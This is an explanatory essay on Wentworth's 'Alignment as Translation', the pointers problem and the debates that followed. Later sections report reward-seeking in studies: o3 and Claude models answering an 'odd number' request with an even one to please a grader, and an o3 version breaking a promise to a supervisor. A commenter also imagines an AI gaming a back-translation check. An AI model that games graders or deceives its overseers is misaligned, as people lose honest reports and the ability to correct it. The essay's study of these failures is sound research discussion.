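# John Wentworth's "Alignment as Translation": Carrying Human Concepts into an AI's Model of the World

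## What does "Alignment as Translation" argue?

*Alignment as Translation* (2020) is a short essay by John Wentworth, posted on 19 March on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) risk post their work. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, said that Wentworth, an independent researcher, focuses on formalizing abstraction. The essay argues that translation is the core of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. People frame their wants in human concepts, but an AI may describe the world in quite different ones, so somebody or something has to translate between them.

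Suppose a woman leaving on holiday asks a robot to look after the cat. She has a world model, an internal representation of how things work, which she uses to predict that the cat will be hungry by evening and will hide if the neighbours' children come in. Her ontology, the set of things and properties her world model uses to describe the world, includes cats, hunger and hiding places. The robot has a world model too, but its ontology might consist of a few million points in space, each with a colour, a temperature and a speed. The robot could use this model to predict very accurately where the warm patch on the sofa will be in ten minutes, but nothing in the model corresponds to "cat", let alone to "look after". Translating her request means restating it in terms of those points while keeping its meaning.

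### From cheap computing to the interface

Wentworth starts by treating a new technology as a change in which economic constraints bind, an approach he takes from an earlier post, *Technology Changes Constraints*. The constraints on compute (processing power and memory) and information (sensors and data) keep loosening, and he asks what happens in the limit as the prices of both go to zero.

Wentworth's answer is "essentially" omniscience. Software would have a perfect model of the physical world down to the microscopic level, could run any query on it, and would predict almost without error, apart from quantum noise. This doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason about any subject as people can. Special-purpose programs would also approach omniscience if they had enough compute and data. An AGI would presumably be closer to it, since it could infer more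 about things that no sensor observes and could run larger queries on the same hardware. Wentworth leaves open how much closer it would be.

Once those constraints no longer bind, the bottleneck is an interface through which people can specify what they want. The owner of such a model could find out where any given molecule will be next Tuesday, but people seldom care where individual molecules are. They want things like a healthy cat or an oak tree that survives the drought.

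This is hard even with such a good model because the model has no built-in human concepts. Wentworth's example is the word "cat". The model includes the air vibrations of the spoken word and the cells and biomolecules of the animal, but it has no built-in link between the two. It also lacks the concepts "tree", "rock" and "human". He argues that adding such concepts would only make the predictions worse, because software that can follow every component separately loses detail when it lumps them together. The model includes every particle of the cat, but it doesn't specify which particles count as the cat, or which changes count as harm to it and which, such as shedding hair, do not.

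So the structure of a very precise model generally doesn't match the structure of human wants, and someone or something has to translate before the model is useful. "As I see it, this is the central problem of alignment," Wentworth writes. In the comments under *Alignment as Translation*, he defended the word "central" by arguing that every scheme for safe AI needs translation, whether the AI is purely a tool with no goals of its own, the AI maximizes some measure of value, or several AIs or people divide the work. Even so, the problem could be much easier in some designs than in others. Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay in the Alignment Newsletter on 8 April 2020, liked the view but doubted that translation was *the* central problem.

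### Five candidates for the translator

Wentworth considers five ways to translate human concepts into the machine's low-level terms, and he illustrates each by analogy with translating English into Korean.

**People translate by hand.** This is the current approach, and it resembles a person translating English into Korean unaided. Programmers do it whenever they break a wish down into steps that a computer can execute. Wentworth treats assembly code, in which the programmer spells out a processor's elementary operations, as a real instance of the problem and not just a comparison. High-level languages do not change much, because even Python has no notion of "oak tree" and its structure is far closer to assembly code than to anything in a human head. Translating by hand takes a lot of skilled labour, is prone to mistakes, and does not scale, because each new wish needs a new translation.

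**People translate with better tools.** The English speaker still does the translating but has a dictionary, a spell-checker and a grammar-checker. The equivalent for AI would be programming languages of a much higher level than today's. Wentworth finds this plausible but unlikely to succeed, since it would probably take major theoretical breakthroughs, such as a way to formally define "tree" in terms of low-level observations. If researchers did learn to write such definitions, they could probably use them for something easier than a new programming language. He concedes that the analogy is weak here, because anyone with an English-Korean dictionary would already be most of the way to automatic translation.

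**The machine learns from examples.** The programmer supplies many cases and the software fills in the gaps between them, which is roughly how machine learning works. Wentworth again thinks success is unlikely, partly because of the track record. He calls programming by example, including machine learning, notoriously unreliable, though he was judging the systems of early 2020. His other reason concerns how the method works, and it has held up better. Any set of examples fits more than one rule. If someone labels a thousand photographs "oak tree" and all of them were taken in summer, the label could mean "oak tree" or "oak tree in leaf". The software needs some principle for choosing between the two, and where its structure differs from a human's, there is no reason to expect it to fill the gaps the way a person would find obvious.

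Wentworth does not rule out that some design would divide the world as people do, since different humans tend to pick out similar objects. But he thinks finding such a design would take more than large amounts of data, because the principle for filling the gaps is itself a specification of how to translate. A person's idea of what makes a good low-level description of an oak tree is as abstract as the idea of an oak tree, so somebody has to translate that idea too. In the analogy, an English speaker points at trees and says "tree", then points at cars and says "car", in front of Korean speakers who do not realize that this is a language lesson. They received instructions in Korean, but they were not told to learn the speaker's language, so they might think the speaker is taking an inventory.

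**The machine learns from incentives.** In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when the result is good. This is like an employer who gives the Korean speakers no instructions and pays them whenever they happen to translate something correctly. The employer must then be able to recognize a correct translation, and Wentworth holds that knowing what to reward is no easier than specifying what one wants. The employer has replaced the problem of translating English into Korean with that of translating English into incentives. Wentworth sees room for clever tricks, such as having a second group translate the Korean back into English. He grants that incentives might in principle be easier to specify than physical outcomes, but he had seen no compelling evidence that they are. Attempts to specify incentives seemed to him to have the same surprising corner cases and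 the same long tail of rare cases, which seldom appear in testing but together carry much of the value or risk.

**The AI translates.** Wentworth calls this the obvious general answer and expects it to happen eventually. The difficulty is getting started, because "translate the things humans want into low-level specifications" is itself a high-level human idea, like "oak tree". Somebody has to put it into low-level terms before an AI can act on it. Similarly, a Korean speaker who doesn't know that anyone wants them to learn English won't start until somebody conveys "please learn this language" in a form they understand.

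### The first translation

This last approach makes the task much smaller. Only one phrase has to be translated by some other means. Once the learner knows what examples are for, plenty of them, such as pointing at trees, can teach the rest.

The one phrase, however, is beyond the AI's help, since the AI could help only if it already knew that people wanted a translation. Wentworth calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and "the first-translation problem" is a more descriptive name for it. "Screw up that first translation, and nothing else will work," he warns. Shah's summary, which Wentworth endorsed, makes the same point about the whole list: each approach seems only to reduce the amount of translation that people need, and none supplies the very first one. (Whether people could repair a first translation that was nearly right became the main dispute between the two.)

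If only one phrase has to be translated by hand, Wentworth's complaint about labour largely goes away, because a large team could spend years on it. His complaint about error becomes more serious, because everything afterwards depends on that phrase. The theoretical gap remains. If nobody can formally define "tree", it is hard to see how anybody could define "find out what these people mean and do that", which looks more difficult.

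One commenter suggested getting round the difficulty by dividing labour in AI as large businesses and armies do, where the top does the inventive, unpredictable thinking and the lower ranks carry out orders. A slow system would devise strategy, a fast one would follow rules, and people would check the messages between them, which would have to be in a language humans can read. Wentworth answered that rules written for human readers would still need translating into something a computer can run, with the intent intact, and that this is basically the whole alignment problem again. He worried that "the rules don't always mean what we want them to mean," not that an AI might break them. A Python interpreter always follows the rules of Python, yet its behaviour surprises programmers all the time.

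The commenter replied that natural language is a central part of AGI, so any system general enough to worry about would handle human-readable rules anyway. Wentworth did not really address this. He asked what the abbreviation "NL" stood for and noted that he had compared the task to alignment, not to AGI. Another participant gave a better answer, arguing that even if an AGI understood what a person means as well as another person does, all the difficulty that makes law a contentious field would remain. One would also still want a constitution to be recognizable after the AI had thought about it for 300 years under pressure to read it differently. The commenter's point still partly weakens Wentworth's analogy, because the Korean speaker in it starts with no English, while a system that learned human language as part of becoming capable would already have that knowledge.

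### How much depends on the limit?

The argument opens with software that is close to omniscient, and two groups of comments put pressure on that opening.

Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked why Wentworth assumed that an AGI would understand the world at a low level. Byrnes expected it to develop a model with entities at many levels at once, much as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited compute and information will often learn such models. He still kept the low level as the target for translation, partly because a system with abundant compute predicts better by modelling the low level directly and doesn't need the higher levels. His main reason, which applies even when compute is limited, was that translating into an AI's high-level concepts is easier only to the extent that they resemble human ones. He saw no reason to expect a resemblance, except in so far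 as the low-level structure of the world determines which concepts a mind will form. Studying how human concepts relate to that structure would therefore also help researchers learn when an AI is likely to form similar ones. Wentworth later developed this idea under the name of natural abstraction.

This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. In the essay, human concepts are missing from the machine's model because they would hinder it, whereas in the reply to Byrnes, the model may well contain high-level concepts, but nobody can count on them being the same as ours. Shah noticed the difference and changed the newsletter's wording to reflect it. The draft had said that an AI's abstractions could be detailed low-level simulations. The published version says that they "could be very alien to us" and mentions such simulations only as one possibility.

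Another commenter objected to the limit itself, arguing that a finite computer cannot contain a fine-grained representation of the whole universe. The commenter added that cheap processing does not make infinite computers free, because the cost of each additional unit rises with scale, and a planet-sized computer would be extremely expensive. Wentworth replied that the commenter had misread "in the limit". The quantity e^(−x) is never zero for any finite x, but it approaches zero as x grows, and he was claiming only that software approaches omniscience in the same sense.

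The commenter replied that representing one atom takes more than one atom, and that costs rise as resources run short. Wentworth answered that the cost of an extra unit of compute may well rise with scale at any given date, but that the whole cost curve falls over time. Under Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing, it falls roughly as e^(−kt), where t is time and k is about ln(2)/(18 months). The price therefore halves about every 18 months, so after fifteen years a fixed amount of compute costs about a thousandth of what it did. The commenter countered that this continues only until it meets a hard limit, such as a lack of resources.

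Wentworth has the stronger argument about the price of compute, but not about the quantity needed. However cheap a fixed amount of compute becomes, a particle-by-particle model of the Earth would still require more matter than the Earth contains. Literal omniscience is therefore doubtful, even as something that software steadily approaches, but Wentworth's argument doesn't require it. The same commenter remarked in passing that the real issue is "going beyond human cognitive limitations", and that is enough for the step to the interface. If the power to predict and act grows faster than people's ability to say what they want, then saying what they want becomes the bottleneck.

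The claim that high-level concepts only impede prediction is weaker, because it holds only for a machine with unlimited compute. A machine with limited compute benefits from treating a cat as one thing, as people do, because this takes far less computation than tracking the cat's molecules. Real systems therefore have a reason to form high-level concepts. Whether a particular system will have a particular concept is an open question, although Wentworth is certain that "cat" and "oak tree" will be absent from such systems' models. The size of the first-translation problem depends on the answer. If an AI already has a concept close to "learn what these people mean", nobody needs to define one in terms of atoms, but somebody still has to distinguish that concept from similar ones in the AI's model and get the AI to act on it.

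## Can a flawed first translation be corrected?

Rohin Shah's doubt about the word "central" led to a long exchange with Wentworth in the comments under *Alignment as Translation*. Shah pointed out that the essay leaves out optimization, in which an AI searches for the actions that best achieve some goal. Without it, he probably wouldn't argue that AI is a serious risk, because if an AI misread a request and started doing something strange, people would notice and turn it off.

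### Undo buttons and off switches

Wentworth answered that what makes alignment hard is different from what makes AI dangerous. Anything with extreme capabilities is dangerous, with or without goals, as a nuclear silo with a confusing interface would be. He imagined an AI with no goals that can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it, for example by designing and printing a virus. If people understand it as poorly as they understood the systems of 2020, and it surprises its users about as often, things will end badly.

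Smaller accidents might give people a warning first, but Wentworth listed several ways this could fail. People may ignore the risks of a system that is usually very useful, or engineers may patch each error without fixing the cause. He also suggested that problems could be harder to notice in an AI without a goal. An optimizing AI searches out the gaps in its instructions, so testers may see them early, whereas the gaps in a goalless system's instructions can stay hidden until an unusual request exposes one.

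Shah accepted that a system without goals could be dangerous but thought it called for different remedies. He would make sure the system acted slowly and had an undo button, much as he assumed nuclear power plants have several ways of shutting down. People would have to translate these requirements too, but that seemed easier than translating what humans want in general. The remedies might not be enough against an optimizer, which could deliberately stop him from pressing the button.

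Wentworth had three objections. First, "slow" here means roughly that a human has time to double-check, which makes everything expensive, and many customers want things that are fast or irreversible. Second, the extra checking would add only a handful of feedback cycles to the millions or billions in a system's training, though he granted that these might be of higher quality. Third, "reversible" is a high-level human idea. If a machine fells an old oak and plants a sapling, the number of trees is unchanged, but few people would say that the machine had undone the damage.

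The commenter who proposed dividing labour between slow and fast systems also thought automatic shutdown was a solved problem. High-frequency trading systems, for instance, can stop by themselves if the market moves too much. Wentworth replied that engineers know to watch for this only because somebody foresaw the problem or it happened once and the industry survived. A powerful AI is harder to see into, and people may not survive the first big mistake.

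### 99% or 96.5%?

Shah guessed that slow, reversible action would eliminate about 95% of the problems. Engineers could start with simple tasks that people can check quickly, and fix the bugs. They could then move on to harder tasks, letting the system work faster and with less supervision.

In reply, Wentworth pointed to the long tail of problems. He expected that eliminating 95% of the problems would produce less than 10% of the value, perhaps less than 1%, and remove only a small fraction of the risk. He based the claim about value mostly on his experience of trying to automate things in industry. As for risk, if the remaining 5% of problems are deadly and bound to come up eventually, but too rare to appear in testing, then people are hardly any safer. Shah agreed that most of the value usually lies in the tail, but he thought people could use the 95% system to help design one that translates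 better and eliminates 99% of the risk, then repeat this until almost no risk remained.

Wentworth thought it optimistic to expect so much help from a product that delivers 10% of the value. He thought it would more likely get people to a 96% solution, which might deliver 15% of the value and get them to 96.5%. These successive improvements might never come close to handling the tail. Shah replied that this was possible, and that he intuitively disagreed but had no good arguments for his view.

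The table below extends both sets of numbers as an illustration, since neither man went beyond the figures already given. Shah's column assumes that every round removes four-fifths of the remaining errors, as the step from 5% to 1% does. Wentworth's assumes that each gain is half the previous one.

| Round | Errors left, Shah's pattern | Errors left, Wentworth's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
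| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 3.25% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 3.125% |

In Wentworth's column, the error rate after *n* rounds is 3% + 2% × (1/2)^*n*. The gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2 percentage points, so the error rate falls from 5% towards 3% and never reaches zero.

Researchers could tell the two patterns apart by measuring the share of remaining errors that each round removes. The size of the gains is not enough, because it shrinks in both columns. The share stays at 80% in Shah's pattern, but in Wentworth's it falls from 20% to 12.5%, then to about 7% and 4%. Researchers would have to track it over several generations of systems, using new test cases each time and judging results without relying on the translation under test. Rare failures make this harder, since a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses requires about 30,000 trials. Researchers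 would also have to weigh errors by severity, because errors that stay at 3% permanently are tolerable if they are harmless slips but not if they are disasters.

Wentworth also objected that if someone's data determine a quantity only to within 5%, no processing of the same data will narrow it further. He compared Shah's plan to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translating. The request might come out as "what would you say if you wanted to convey X?" when the speaker meant "what should I say if I want to convey X?" The answers are usually the same. But a friend who wants to tell his mother that he'll be late might say "It's me, I'll be late," which works for him because she knows his voice. Someone who has only the dictionary can't tell which question they asked.

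Shah conceded that his plan doesn't get around the first-translation problem and shouldn't be expected to succeed on the first try. People would keep trying, and if everything went wrong they would "just unplug the AI system and start over." They would get new information by seeing whether the AI did what they wanted. He acknowledged that, as a result, nobody could ever ask for something completely novel without a human there to confirm the result. Wentworth answered that people would need to observe the rare cases in particular, and would have very few of them. The AI would have to generalize from those few, so people would also have to translate how it should generalize.

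Trying again brings in new information, so Shah can answer the objection about data as long as people can see the errors and survive them. For rare or invisible errors, people need a check that works before anything goes wrong.

### Translating back

One such check is Wentworth's trick of having a second group translate the Korean back and rewarding both groups if the result matches the original. A commenter imagined an AI version in which a human gives instructions to an AI in a game world, a second AI watches and reports what the first one does, and the human compares the report with the instructions. The commenter worried that the acting AI would eventually write the instructions down in the game for the reporting AI to read out, so the report would match perfectly even though nobody had carried out the instructions.

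A round trip can show that information survives without showing that the translation in the middle is right. Requiring fluent Korean in the middle would rule out plain copying, but not other errors. If the first group always swapped the Korean words for "cat" and "dog", and the second group always reversed the swap, every sentence would come back intact. Only someone who knew both languages, or who watched what a Korean reader did with the text, would notice. Wentworth's essay does suggest giving the Korean text to another speaker and seeing what they do.

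In September 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how anyone could train a language model to try its best to explain Klingon text in English if no translations existed and nobody spoke both languages. Klingon stands in for an alien language. The model is trained on plenty of text in each language and becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it "knows" what the Klingon means.

Human feedback doesn't help much, because the judges can't tell which of two explanations of a Klingon sentence is better. Having two AIs argue in front of a human doesn't help much either. If one claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other "minor success", the evidence is spread thinly over many passages, and to interpret each passage they would have to agree on its other words. Christiano's "vague hope" was to train a helper whose explanations let a human predict the next word of a Klingon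 text. But the helper that does this best might be another copy of the Klingon model, which would supply predictions without explaining anything. He considered this a core open question for alignment, since AIs will increasingly have knowledge that no human has.

### Turning activations into words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It describes a method for reading a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes between receiving text and producing text, by translating them into words and back. The researchers trained two more language models together. The activation verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and the activation reconstructor is trained to recover the activation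 from that description alone.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers score only the recovered numbers. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training minimizes the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

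Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing *h̄* scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The pair scored about 0.3–0.4 at the start of this joint training and reached 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about what the activation represents. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. This resembles the commenter's worry about two AIs passing the instruction along, though the parallel with Wentworth's essay is an interpretation. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude, at their request, imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting. The English text between the two models therefore came from a rough translation that people had arranged beforehand,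 and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

As the reconstruction score rose, the descriptions became more informative on five tests where the researchers could anticipate what an activation should contain, though on one test accuracy went only from 83% to 86%. But the verbalizer's descriptions also included made-up details, such as a named historical source that was not in the original passage, and they were more reliable about broad themes than about specifics. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

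Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score dropped only slightly. This is good evidence that the two models were not passing information through odd wording. These tests wouldn't detect a consistent swap of "cat" and "dog", however, because the swap would survive a paraphrase.

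That requires evidence from outside the loop, which the researchers collected. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the new line then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

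The method is useful in practice despite its errors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, an auditing AI with the method succeeded 12–15% of the time in finding the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, compared with less than 3% without it. As a way of correcting a translation, the method supports Wentworth's point about data, because the round trip improved the descriptions but the researchers needed other evidence to learn which of them were true.

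### Have fluent language models solved it?

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, Wentworth used it as an example of translation. GPT-3 could add numbers, but the user had to type a few worked sums first to get it to do so reliably. He called this the quintessential alignment problem. Because GPT-3 imitated human writing, the user had to find an opening that, in human writing, would probably lead to the answer. He predicted that it would be hard to get such a model to write things that people cannot yet write, such as a workable design for a cheap fusion generator, because cranks have written most of the supposed designs for one.

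This has since changed. People ask current models for things in plain language and mostly get what they meant, and developers train models on results as well as on imitation. One commenter in 2020 had expected roughly this, arguing that OpenAI could solve most of what Wentworth described with a few months' work on its interface. Wentworth's reply, which has held up better than his example, was that a system trained to label photographs of koalas can learn either "koala" or "whatever process produces the label 'koala'", and the second predicts the labels better. The difference matters a great deal when the label is "people got what they wanted", though it hardly matters for koalas.

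*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, a 2022 post, separates two tasks that people often conflate when discussing alignment. Mesatranslation is conveying goals to systems that understand the world less well than people do, and the author expected ordinary progress in AI to solve most of it. Metatranslation is conveying goals to systems whose concepts go beyond human ones. The author thought this was much harder and invited anyone who disagreed to explain how to translate a rat's model of the world into human terms. One commenter replied that people may not need metatranslation, because they could rely on a large organization of AIs, each no cleverer than a human genius but running a thousand times faster.

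The post also takes up a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent AI may understand that its programmers meant something other than what they wrote. But unless its goal includes what they meant, it will care about that only as a means to achieving what they wrote.

There is now some experimental evidence on this. One test uses a phrase that is not hard to translate. A user asks for a random "odd number", while a stray block of metadata mentions a grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) that rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training returned 4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 do much the same in a similar test, though its behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

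Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency more systematically. They took four versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. They then trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents about what different parties want. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users or developers prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is how much more often the favoured style appears when the grader is the one who wants it:

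gap = rate(grader wants the style, users don't) − rate(users want the style, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers gave the two parties conflicting preferences because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might otherwise assume that users shared it. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's gap tended to grow from the earliest version to the latest, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

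They also tried this with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and 9% of the time when they described the reverse. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an example, the late version recalled that the company's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke the promise.

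The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main coding tests. The method also depends on a translation, because the word "grader" in the documents has to match whatever the model uses to represent its grader. Still, the late version could state what its developers wanted and acted on something else, so although fluency has solved much of the problem of telling a system what we want, it has not ensured that the system acts on it.

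This is a problem for Shah's plan of trying things and seeing whether the AI did what people wanted. A model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like an obedient one whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the tests may never produce the failures that people need to learn from. Shah himself had said that the standard argument against testing is that it fails against an optimizer. But Højmark and colleagues found the divergence by deliberately creating the conflict instead of waiting for a rare accident, and Shah's plan needs this kind of check. Correcting the bad behaviour may be harder than finding it. The researchers warn that training against it may change only what the model believes the grader rewards.

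## What would a correct translation have to preserve?

Every check on a translation, whether trying again after a mistake or translating back, assumes that somebody could in principle say what a correct translation is. *Alignment as Translation* says only that it should keep the meaning of what people want. Later that year, in *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asked what keeping that meaning involves. He called this question the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, except for AI that purely imitates humans.

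### Caring about things nobody observes

The woman with the cat wants it to be well while she is away, and cheerful photographs are only evidence that it is. If the cat fell sick and a robot sent her last month's photographs, she would be satisfied without getting what she wants.

Wentworth describes such a person with a standard model from decision theory. Her world model consists of variables connected by cause and effect. Her utility function gives each possible state of those variables a number, which is higher the more she likes that state. She chooses the action *a* that maximizes her expected utility:

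E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A* = *a*)]

*X* stands for all the variables in her world model, *u* for her utility function and *A* for her action. The "do" means that she sets the action herself rather than just observing it. E is an average over the states she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Real people aren't this rational, but the problem arises even for someone who is.

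Most of the variables in *X* are latent variables, which she infers rather than observes directly. Only light reaches her eyes, and from it she infers that there is a cat and that the cat is hungry. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables like these.

So *u*(*X*), the utility of the actual state, differs from E[*u*(*X*)], her estimate of it. She has to act on the estimate, but she wants the actual utility to be high. She may never learn what it was. In reviewing his own post for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, Wentworth gave the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. You would mind if they left it off, even though you might never find out.

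An AI that helps her should therefore aim at *u*(*X*). But *u* takes its inputs from her world model, and the AI has a different one. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another world model, correspond to her latent variables. It includes defining "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI an objective. He took the name from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. To the woman, "the cat" feels like a pointer to something in the world rather than a variable in a model, and the problem is to find out what it points to.

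### Mass graves and strangers

Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that seldom makes the news. None of the pictures show it, so she ranks this world the same as one without genocide. She ranks other worlds low because their pictures show mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts. Because the AI has learned only what raises her estimate of a world, it may conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news.

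The AI could ask her to rank its possible actions instead. It would then maximize E[*u*(*X*) | do(the AI's action)], where the average still comes from her world model because *u* has no meaning outside it. As Wentworth points out, this works only if she can think through the consequences, her model predicts them accurately, and her model can represent the action. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't usefully rank proposals for editing wheat genes.

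Watching her behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. She values the happiness of people she will never meet, but if her choices make no predictable difference to them, we can't infer from those choices how much she values their happiness. She doesn't need to think about these people when she decides. If her utility is a sum, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + …, and a decision affects only *X*₃, she can compare her options on *f*₃(*X*₃) and ignore the other terms.

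Behaviour is ambiguous even about people she does affect. For any utility function over latent variables, one can construct another that depends only on her observations *O* and her actions:

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *O* = *o*, do(*A* = *a*)]

The average of *u*′ over what she might observe equals the original expected utility, so someone who maximizes *u*′ makes exactly the same choices as someone who maximizes *u*. You couldn't tell from their choices that the person maximizing *u* cares about her friend's happiness, while the one maximizing *u*′ cares only about the signs of it.

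Some commenters doubted that people care about the actual state. One argued that rich people's small donations show that they value their self-image more than the happiness of strangers. Another wanted friends to be truly happy only because he expected any illusion to break eventually. The donations are a fair reason not to take people at their word. But expecting illusions to break can't explain why anyone would care about the name on the spacecraft, or about what happens to their children after their own death.

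### Three states behind a smile

Wentworth also notes that people's values can depend on internal differences between things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face is really a rictus grin.

Suppose an AI distinguishes three states behind a smile. A contented person smiles because life is going well, a pretending person smiles to hide misery, and a person with a forced smile has an implant that makes them smile. The AI learns the word "happy" from 10,000 cases of smiling people, and it could translate the word in two ways.

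| State behind the smile | Training cases | If "happy" means contented | If "happy" means smiling without pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 9,000 | happy | happy |
| Pretending | 990 | not happy | not happy |
| Forced | 10 | not happy | happy |

The translations agree on 9,990 cases out of 10,000, or 99.9%. If engineers test the AI on 100 new cases drawn the same way, there is about a 90% chance that none will involve a forced smile. If the people who labelled the training cases overlooked the implants and marked all ten as happy, the wrong translation would fit the labels perfectly while the right one would not.

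Now suppose the AI has 1,000 hours to make 1,000 miserable people happy. Making one person contented takes ten hours, and fitting an implant takes one. If "happy" means contented, the AI makes 100 people contented. If "happy" means smiling without pretending, it fits 1,000 implants and counts 1,000 happy people, although none of them is any more contented.

The two translations disagree exactly as often as forced smiles occur. Forced smiles occurred 0.1% of the time in training, but once the AI acts, it can raise that frequency to 100%. A correct translation therefore has to preserve the distinctions people care about, including in cases that are rare now but that an optimizer would make common.

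This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives as the reason getting pointers right matters. An approximate description of what people value is almost never good enough once something powerful optimizes for it.

### What if there are no ghosts?

The smile example has a right answer, since contentment exists and the AI can represent it. But Wentworth also considers someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy. Because ghosts don't exist, there is nothing to faithfully translate the word "ghosts" into.

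Many concepts do correspond to something in the world. An alien with a very different world model could still notice the pattern that people call "tree", because examining one tree tells it something about others. A solution to the pointers problem would have to specify which latent variables correspond to something in the world, and what that something is.

An AI that plans with the person's world model inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses its own better model instead, that model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on. Designers can't choose the person's model, although they can improve the AI's.

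One commenter saw no danger in this, because an AI that tried to please ghosts would only waste some effort, as people do. That may be true of ghosts, but the worry also applies to happiness, cats and nearly everything else people value, since an accurate low-level description of the world need not include any of them.

De Blanc described this problem before Wentworth's post, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). When an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, its goal still refers to things in the old ontology and may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan towards its goal.

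In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy judged the question important but not that novel. She considered it very similar to de Blanc's, except that the translation is from a user to an AI rather than within a single agent that changes its mind. She also thought Wentworth had left out the important fact that people learn. A person has a prior, a range of hypotheses about the world with a probability attached to each, rather than one fixed world model. Learning that one hypothesis is wrong needn't leave the person's values undefined, provided those values apply to every hypothesis in the range.

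To make them apply, Kosoy proposed a fixed and deliberately loose description of the world, called the ontological model. It contains the states the person cares about, a reward for each state, and rules that only partly determine which state comes next. Every hypothesis is a more detailed description with an interpretation map ι, which assigns each detailed state *s* to a state in the ontological model. The reward for *s* is then *r*(ι(*s*)), the reward of the state it maps to. The map must also respect the ontological model's rules.

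In the smile example, the ontological model might contain only "happy" and "unhappy", with a rule that happy people tend to go back to whatever made them happy. One hypothesis might describe people in terms of souls and another in terms of nerve cells, but each would need a map specifying which of its states count as happy. If people with implants run away from the clinic, a map that counts forced smiles as happiness breaks the rule.

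This explains how values can survive a change of world model. For a real person, though, somebody would still have to discover the ontological model and the maps. The ontological model also never changes, so someone whose model includes ghosts would have to fit every later discovery around them.

Kosoy also left open what guarantees are possible when no observation can distinguish two hypotheses. Her earlier article, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, covers the easier situation in which an agent can't perceive its reward but can estimate it by experiment, though the experiment may have a downside. Removing an implant and asking the person how they feel would be such an experiment.

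### Whose judgement decides?

Demski raised a different objection in the comments under Wentworth's post. He thought that researchers shouldn't impose a method of matching concepts from outside, because the person whose concepts are being matched has preferences about how to handle a mismatch. An AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese may make plans that she has no reason to trust, even if it has her utility function exactly right. Demski concluded that an AI should learn a person's prior as well as her values. By her prior he meant the one she would endorse on reflection, not whatever she happens to believe. If she would trust the AI's methods of learning about the world, an AI that started from her prior would come to trust them too, so she loses nothing by having it start there.

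Kosoy agreed but asked how an AI with the person's values and prior could do any better than the person, if the person already acts nearly as well as that prior allows. She answered that the AI has other ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

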